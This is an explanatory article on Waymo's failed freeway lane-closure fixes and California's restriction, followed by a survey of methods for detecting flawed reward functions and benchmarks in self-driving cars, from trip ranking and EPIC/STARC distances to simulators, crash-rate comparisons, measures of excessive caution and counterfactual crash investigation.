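In its June recall, Waymo also defined the problem narrowly, as one of construction zones. By November it was describing the problem as one of closed freeway lanes. Police and debris can also close lanes, and a list of planned roadworks does not help with those closures. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman doubts that a company can track every real-world hazard as it arises, and Waymo's experience in November supports him. Tiền Phong reports that on 6 November the company restricted where its cars could drive,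 to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove past cones into a work area.

Koopman asks why these corrections are so hard to get right and whether Waymo's switch to end-to-end machine learning is to blame, but offers no evidence that the switch explains the incursions. In end-to-end learning, engineers train a single system to turn sensor data into driving, rather than writing separate rules for each task. Retraining such a system to avoid cones could change its behaviour elsewhere, and it may have no explicit list of priorities for engineers to reorder.

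Waymo may also have had too little evidence that the June remedy worked. If a tenth of its 500,000 weekly trips used a freeway, the eight autumn incidents would amount to one in about 33,000 freeway trips. Waymo would then need about 100,000 freeway trips without an incident, or two weeks of full service, to show with 95% confidence that a new version had a lower incident rate. It began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. Simulations and staged closures can provide evidence much faster, but only for the kinds of closure that engineers think to include.

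### What California requires

The restriction stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. CBS News reports that the company must give the Department of Motor Vehicles evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department will then review the corrections and decide whether driverless freeway trips can resume. California's April 2026 rules gave the department the power to restrict part of a company's service, which it used here, so the cars still carry passengers on city streets.

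Reports of the order mention no maximum rate of incursions, no set number of test drives and no timetable. The department therefore has a lot of discretion. This is reasonable after two failed corrections, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

That evidence is hard to collect because the order also bars driverless testing on freeways. Waymo is continuing its tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, but a specialist who sees cones ahead will take over before the car reaches them. A record free of incursions may therefore be due more to the specialists than to the software. For each takeover, Waymo will have to work out what the car would have done, for example by continuing the drive in simulation.

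A test that counted only incursions would also favour excessive caution, since a car that braked hard for every stray cone would pass. The department would need to see how often the cars miss real closures and how often they brake for nonexistent ones. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. The company is keeping its driverless cars off freeways until it has one.

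## Methods for detecting a bad proxy

Waymo's engineers did not find out that their cars would drive between cones until the cars had done it on open freeways. Engineers can catch some faults in an objective much earlier, even before they train a controller. Other faults show up only in simulation, in real traffic or in the investigation of a crash.

### Ranking trips before training

The easiest way to test a reward function is to compare how it ranks possible trips with how people rank them. One of Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks does this with two trips, one that ends in a crash and one in which the car stays parked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of trips with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

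The designer collects a varied set of trips, asks someone who knows the task to rank them, and adds up the reward that each trip would earn. For every pair of trips, the designer then checks whether the reward and the person favour the same one. The coefficient is

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. It runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. The designer needs neither a trained controller nor a correct reward function to compare with.

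Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with four outcomes of a drive. One is a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, and they suppose that people would rather leave the car parked than take that gamble. The table shows their example reward, the 2017 reward from CARLA's developers, for a one-kilometre trip, and an invented reward that deducts a point for making the trip at all.

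| Outcome | People's ranking | Example reward | CARLA reward | Invented reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 10 | 1,003 | −1 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% arrives, 10% crashes | 3 | 4 | 953 | −5.9 |
| Crashes | 4 | −50 | 501 | −50 |
| Coefficient | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The example reward gets one of the six pairs wrong because it ranks the gamble above parking, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6. CARLA's reward gets two pairs wrong because it ranks both the gamble and a certain crash above parking.

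The invented reward also scores 0.67, but it wrongly ranks staying parked above arriving safely, so the car would never leave. The coefficient counts reversed pairs but does not measure their consequences, so it gives the same score to a reckless reward and one that keeps the car parked. A designer therefore needs to see which pairs are reversed.

In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a simulated agent that looks for food and water on a 4 × 4 grid. When they saw only the reward functions and a ranked set of 12 runs, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked the better function 93% of the time. Adding a plot of where the two rankings differed raised this to 95%, and most participants liked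 that version best.

The coefficient also roughly halved the time they took, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excluded ranking the runs. Ranking was also easier in the study than it would be in practice, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure. Passengers, cyclists and residents would not rank a set of drives so consistently.

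Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had judged the runs by eye. When designers had seen the coefficient, agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% when they had not. With five or six people in each group and standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

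Software can help detect a bad proxy. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate rewards for a racing game. The system computes a coefficient for each candidate's agreement with stored preferences and trains agents only on the candidates that score highest. This mainly saves computing time. The stored preferences come largely from a second model that evaluates video of the trained cars, so the coefficient mostly measures agreement with that model, which is itself a proxy for what people want.

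The test's main weakness is that it covers only the trips someone thought to include. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trips and generate theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. On the grid, 12 runs gave nearly the same result as 1,200, but far more can go wrong on a road. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, only the more capable controllers learned to stop on the ramp. Trips from weaker controllers might include no such stop, which would make the average-speed reward look better than it is.

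### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares two reward functions directly, without ranking whole trips. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

1. Remove any shaping that cannot affect which policy is best, by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here s is the situation before action a, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random.
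2. Draw a large sample of steps and calculate the correlation, ρ, between the two adjusted rewards.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two equivalent rewards are 0 apart and two opposite ones are 1 apart. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm of optimising the wrong reward. If a designer uses the best policy under the proxy instead of the best under the true reward, the loss in true reward is at most

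16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward at each step. K allows for situations that an optimised policy meets more often than the sample does. Suppose every reward is +1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. No policy can then do worse than another by more than 200 points, and the limit is 1,600 × K × distance, so it rules something out only if the distance is below 0.125/K. If the best policy under the proxy spends half its time stopped on a ramp and such stops make up 0.01% of the sample, K is at least 5,000, and the distance must be below 0.000025. The guarantee is weakest where optimisation takes a controller somewhere unusual.

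Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC does not limit the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst achievable results. Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), does limit it this way, and also ignores differences in reward that average out. For example, if changing lanes is equally likely to put a car in either of two gaps, rewards of 0 and 10 for the two gaps are equivalent to a reward of 5 for each. A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically. A distance above zero guarantees that some choice of policies would do harm in proportion to that distance.

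Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random decision problems. Distance correlated with actual loss at 0.86 for a standard version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, however, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The method still placed the copy closest and the reversed reward furthest, at 1.71, so the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not as absolute values. STARC also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a distance calculated for dry roads may not hold on ice.

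Both methods need a reference reward that is known to be correct. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have one outside benchmarks, and a designer who did have one could train on it directly. A proxy is still needed when the reference is accurate but too expensive to use throughout training, such as a panel of experts who score each moment of a drive. The panel could score a limited sample, and the designer could use those scores to build a cheaper proxy.

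Designers can also compare rewards with each other. They could measure how much a software update has changed the reward, or check whether rewards learned by different methods agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest that larger groups of similar rewards are more likely to be correct. But agreement is weak reassurance if every designer makes the same omission, and all ten rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail omitted something that matters in driving.

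Most designers therefore train a controller and watch what it does, but this can also mislead them. Suppose people think a car should drive on when the road is clear, pull over when it is blocked, and stop in its lane only as a last resort. If the reward ranks stopping in the lane above pulling over, the car will still drive correctly until it meets a blocked road. Bad driving doesn't prove that the reward is bad either, because the learning algorithm may have failed.

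### Replayed and reactive traffic

Engineers can block the road in a simulator as often as they like, but the result depends on how the other road users behave. The simplest simulators replay recorded drives. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind. The controller receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds, while everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. This needs little enough computation that 143 teams entered the first competition. *NAVSIM* also found that its scores predicted performance in longer simulations better than a plan's distance from the human driver's path did.

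Replay becomes unrealistic once the car departs from the recording. If the car stops for no reason in a moving lane, the recorded driver behind drives into it, because there was nothing to brake for in the recording. NAVSIM's scoring sensibly disregards such collisions when the car is stationary, but then the stop has no consequences for anyone else in the simulation. On a real road, the driver behind might brake hard or swerve into the next lane, and a queue would form. Four seconds is also too short for a queue to form. *BLUE* (2026) similarly points out that NAVSIM's replay omits long-term interaction and the way small errors build up.

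Replay can also produce failures that would not happen on the road. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic collided many times with a car that left its recorded path, while simulated drivers that had learned to react collided with it far less. But the models that best matched recorded driving were not always the best at reacting. An engineer who picks a simulator because its traffic looks realistic may still get simulated drivers that respond badly to an unusual manoeuvre.

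Even among reactive simulators, the choice of traffic model can change which controller looks best. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same planners in two kinds of traffic. In the original nuPlan benchmark, vehicles follow a simple rule and respond only to the vehicle ahead. In the new version, a learned model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the planner's car. These are the scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenarios.

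| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

The ranking of rule-based and learned planners reversed when learned traffic replaced the simplified traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planners had benefited from the simplified traffic. Goodhart's law may also have contributed to their earlier lead, because PDM-Closed chooses its path with a score very similar to the one the benchmark uses to grade it. The learned traffic may favour the learned planners, since both imitate recorded drivers. A controller that does well in both kinds of traffic is therefore a safer choice than one that leads in only one.

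Simulated images add another source of error. *RECAST* (2026) ran one planner through the same encounters with different methods of rendering the other vehicles, and the outcomes differed. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for a system's most likely failures, has all these weaknesses too, because it can find only failures that the simulator can produce.

### Whether a stationary car can score well

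A benchmark's score is itself a proxy, and the drive-or-park comparison works on it as well. NAVSIM multiplies two penalties by a weighted average:

score = collisions × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The collision term is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user, and the road term is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The progress term compares the car's progress with the distance that a reference planner could safely cover. The time-to-collision term is 1 if the car never comes too close to hitting another vehicle.

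Under this formula, a car that stays still on the road gets no points for progress and full marks for everything else, for a score of 7/12 (0.58). A car that covers the full distance smoothly but comes dangerously close to another vehicle gets the same score. A car that has to brake sharply to a stop may lose the comfort points and score about 0.42. Human drivers average 0.95 on the benchmark's filtered scenes, and a car that holds its speed and direction averages 0.22.

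NAVSIM v2 adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), NAVSIM v2 keeps the weights of 5 for progress and time to collision, and gives weights of 2 each to lane keeping and two measures of comfort. A stationary car with full marks for everything except progress would score 11/16, or 0.69. Progress is now a smaller share of the total, so a car loses less of its score by standing still.

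These scores also penalise crashes too little. A crash scores 0 and a perfect drive scores 1, so under the first formula driving beats standing still whenever the risk of a crash is below 5/12, or 42%. This is equivalent to setting the crash penalty, C, to 1.4 in the drive-or-park inequality, whereas a fatal crash called for a penalty of about a million. For v2 the threshold is 31%. The formulas are reasonable for comparing planners that already drive well, but using one as a training reward would encourage reckless driving.

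The nuPlan score penalises standing still more heavily. According to Peng and colleagues, extremely low progress reduces the whole score to zero, as a serious collision does. This catches a car that never moves, but one that hesitates at every junction may still pass. Peng and colleagues therefore also report how often a planner scores above 0.5 on every core measure. In the learned traffic, PDM-Hybrid did so in only 47% of the difficult scenarios, although its average score was 67.

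NAVSIM v2 also addresses part of the replay problem. Its second stage tests the planner again on synthetic continuations of the scene, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the planned path (*FPD-Drive*, 2026).

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Testing in real traffic avoids the doubts about simulated drivers, but evidence accumulates slowly. Koopman and Widen put the American road death rate at one per 74 million miles (119 million km). A fleet would have to drive about three times that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. At Waymo's 500,000 trips a week, this would take 89 weeks if the average trip were 8 km. The company would have changed its software many times by then.

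Crashes that cause injury or damage are more common than fatal ones, so companies can compare those sooner. Waymo has used less severe crashes to predict deaths, but Koopman and Widen doubt that such predictions will be accurate. A single faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet before the company withdrew it, and the company could not have predicted them from its record of minor collisions.

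Whether a driverless car looks safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Based on the crash rates that Cornelisse and colleagues cite, a car that crashed once every 200,000 km would look eight times as safe as San Francisco drivers but four times as dangerous as drivers nationwide. Part of the gap between the two human crash rates may come from counting different kinds of crash.

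A low crash rate can also hide a bad objective. Waymo's school-bus fault caused no reported collisions, so it would barely have affected the company's crash rate. The same applies to any fault that makes a car stop too much.

### Measuring excessive caution

To detect excessive caution, a company would have to measure it as carefully as it measures crashes. The table lists five possible measures. All five are proxies too, so the last column gives a way to improve each one without improving the driving.

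| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained stops | Stops per 1,000 km that no obstacle, signal or instruction called for | The car creeps forward instead of stopping |
| Time blocking traffic | Minutes stopped in a live lane, multiplied by the number of vehicles held up | The company avoids busy streets |
| Remote requests | Requests per 1,000 km, and how long each answer takes | The car guesses instead of asking |
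| Hard braking | Hard stops per 1,000 km, divided into real hazards and false alarms | The car brakes too late or not at all |
| Trip delay | Extra time compared with human drivers on the same route at the same hour | The car speeds |

Combined with crash data, these measures can show whether caution is excessive, meaning that it costs more than it saves. Suppose a software update prevents two crashes in a million trips, each of which would have done $200,000 of harm, and adds 30 seconds to every trip. At $18 an hour, the delay costs each passenger 15 cents, or $150,000 in total, which is less than the $400,000 saved, so the update is worth having. If every trip also delays two other people by 30 seconds, the cost rises to $450,000 and the update is no longer worth having, but a company that counted only its passengers' time would still conclude that it was.

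Anomaly detectors could pick out unusual stops for engineers to review, but they are less likely to flag behaviour that the whole fleet shares.

Outsiders can learn much more about crashes than about excessive caution. California and NHTSA receive crash reports, and recall filings describe some faults that have caused no collision. But companies have refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene, and Waymo has not reported how many of its cars stopped in the San Francisco blackout. Because crashes are public and most needless stops are not, a company that wants to look safe has a reason to tolerate needless stops.

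### Questioning a controller after a crash

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes soid, a tool for finding out after a crash why the car acted as it did. It lets investigators query the car's software much as a lawyer would question a driver.

The tool first uses symbolic execution to translate the program into a logical formula that covers every path through the code. The investigator changes one or more facts in the car's logs, which record what the car perceived. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then works out what the car would have done.

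Investigators can ask what the car did, and what it might have done or would necessarily have done in different circumstances. The answer to a "might" question is yes if the car acts that way in at least one case, while a "would" question requires it to do so in every case. If the logs record another car at position 1.376, the investigator can ask about every position from 1.0 to 1.5 at once, whereas ordinary testing would try only some of them.

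In the main example, a car without the right of way enters a junction because an approaching car is signalling a right turn. The approaching car goes straight on and they collide. Judson and colleagues consider three explanations, which can be distinguished by asking two questions.

| Explanation | Could a different signal have made the car wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
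|---|---|---|
| It drove reasonably and trusted the signal | Yes | No |
| It was impatient and disregarded the risk | No | No |
| It was trying to cause a crash | No | Yes |

The last explanation sounds far-fetched, but a car programmed for insurance fraud might wait in order to lure the other driver into its path.

Investigators could use the same kind of question to settle what Waymo's filings left open about the seven cars that drove between cones in May 2026. They could take each car's logs, set its estimated probability of a lane closure to 100%, and ask whether it would still have entered. If so, its priorities were wrong; if not, it had failed to recognise the closure. This would be harder with an end-to-end system, which may have no separate estimate to change.

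The method requires the company to hand over its program and logs. The company could supply the wrong version of the software or incomplete logs, even if Judson and colleagues are right that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie. Analysing every path takes far more computing than testing does, which limits the size of program the tool can handle. The car in their demonstration drove in a simulated laboratory environment.

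For a controller too large to analyse this way, investigators can alter the logs and rerun the software many times. A single run in which the car waits shows that it might have waited. Reruns can't prove what the car would always do, though thousands that agree are good evidence. Both approaches cover only the car's own decision. To find out whether waiting would have prevented the crash, investigators also need a model of how the other driver would have responded.

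The table matches each method to failures it could reveal and others it is likely to miss.

| Method | What it needs | Failures it could reveal | Failures it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking trips | A varied set of trips that people have ranked | A reward that puts a crash above parking, or parking above a safe trip | Behaviour that nobody included, such as stopping on a ramp |
| EPIC or STARC | A reference reward and a broad sample of steps | An unintended change between two versions of a reward | An omission that both rewards share |
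| Replayed traffic | Recorded drives | Leaving the road, or hitting something within seconds | Queues, and other drivers' reactions to hesitation |
| Reactive traffic | A model of how people respond | Freezing at a merge, or relying on others to give way | Situations outside the model, such as police holding back traffic |
| Crash-rate comparison | Long distances and a matched human baseline | Recklessness that causes common kinds of crash | Needless stops, and rare failures that strike many cars at once |
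| Measures of caution | The company's driving logs | Paralysis, false alarms and queues for remote help | Recklessness that has not yet caused harm |
| Counterfactual questioning | The program and the logs of an incident | Whether priorities or perception caused a particular failure | Faults that nobody thinks to ask about |
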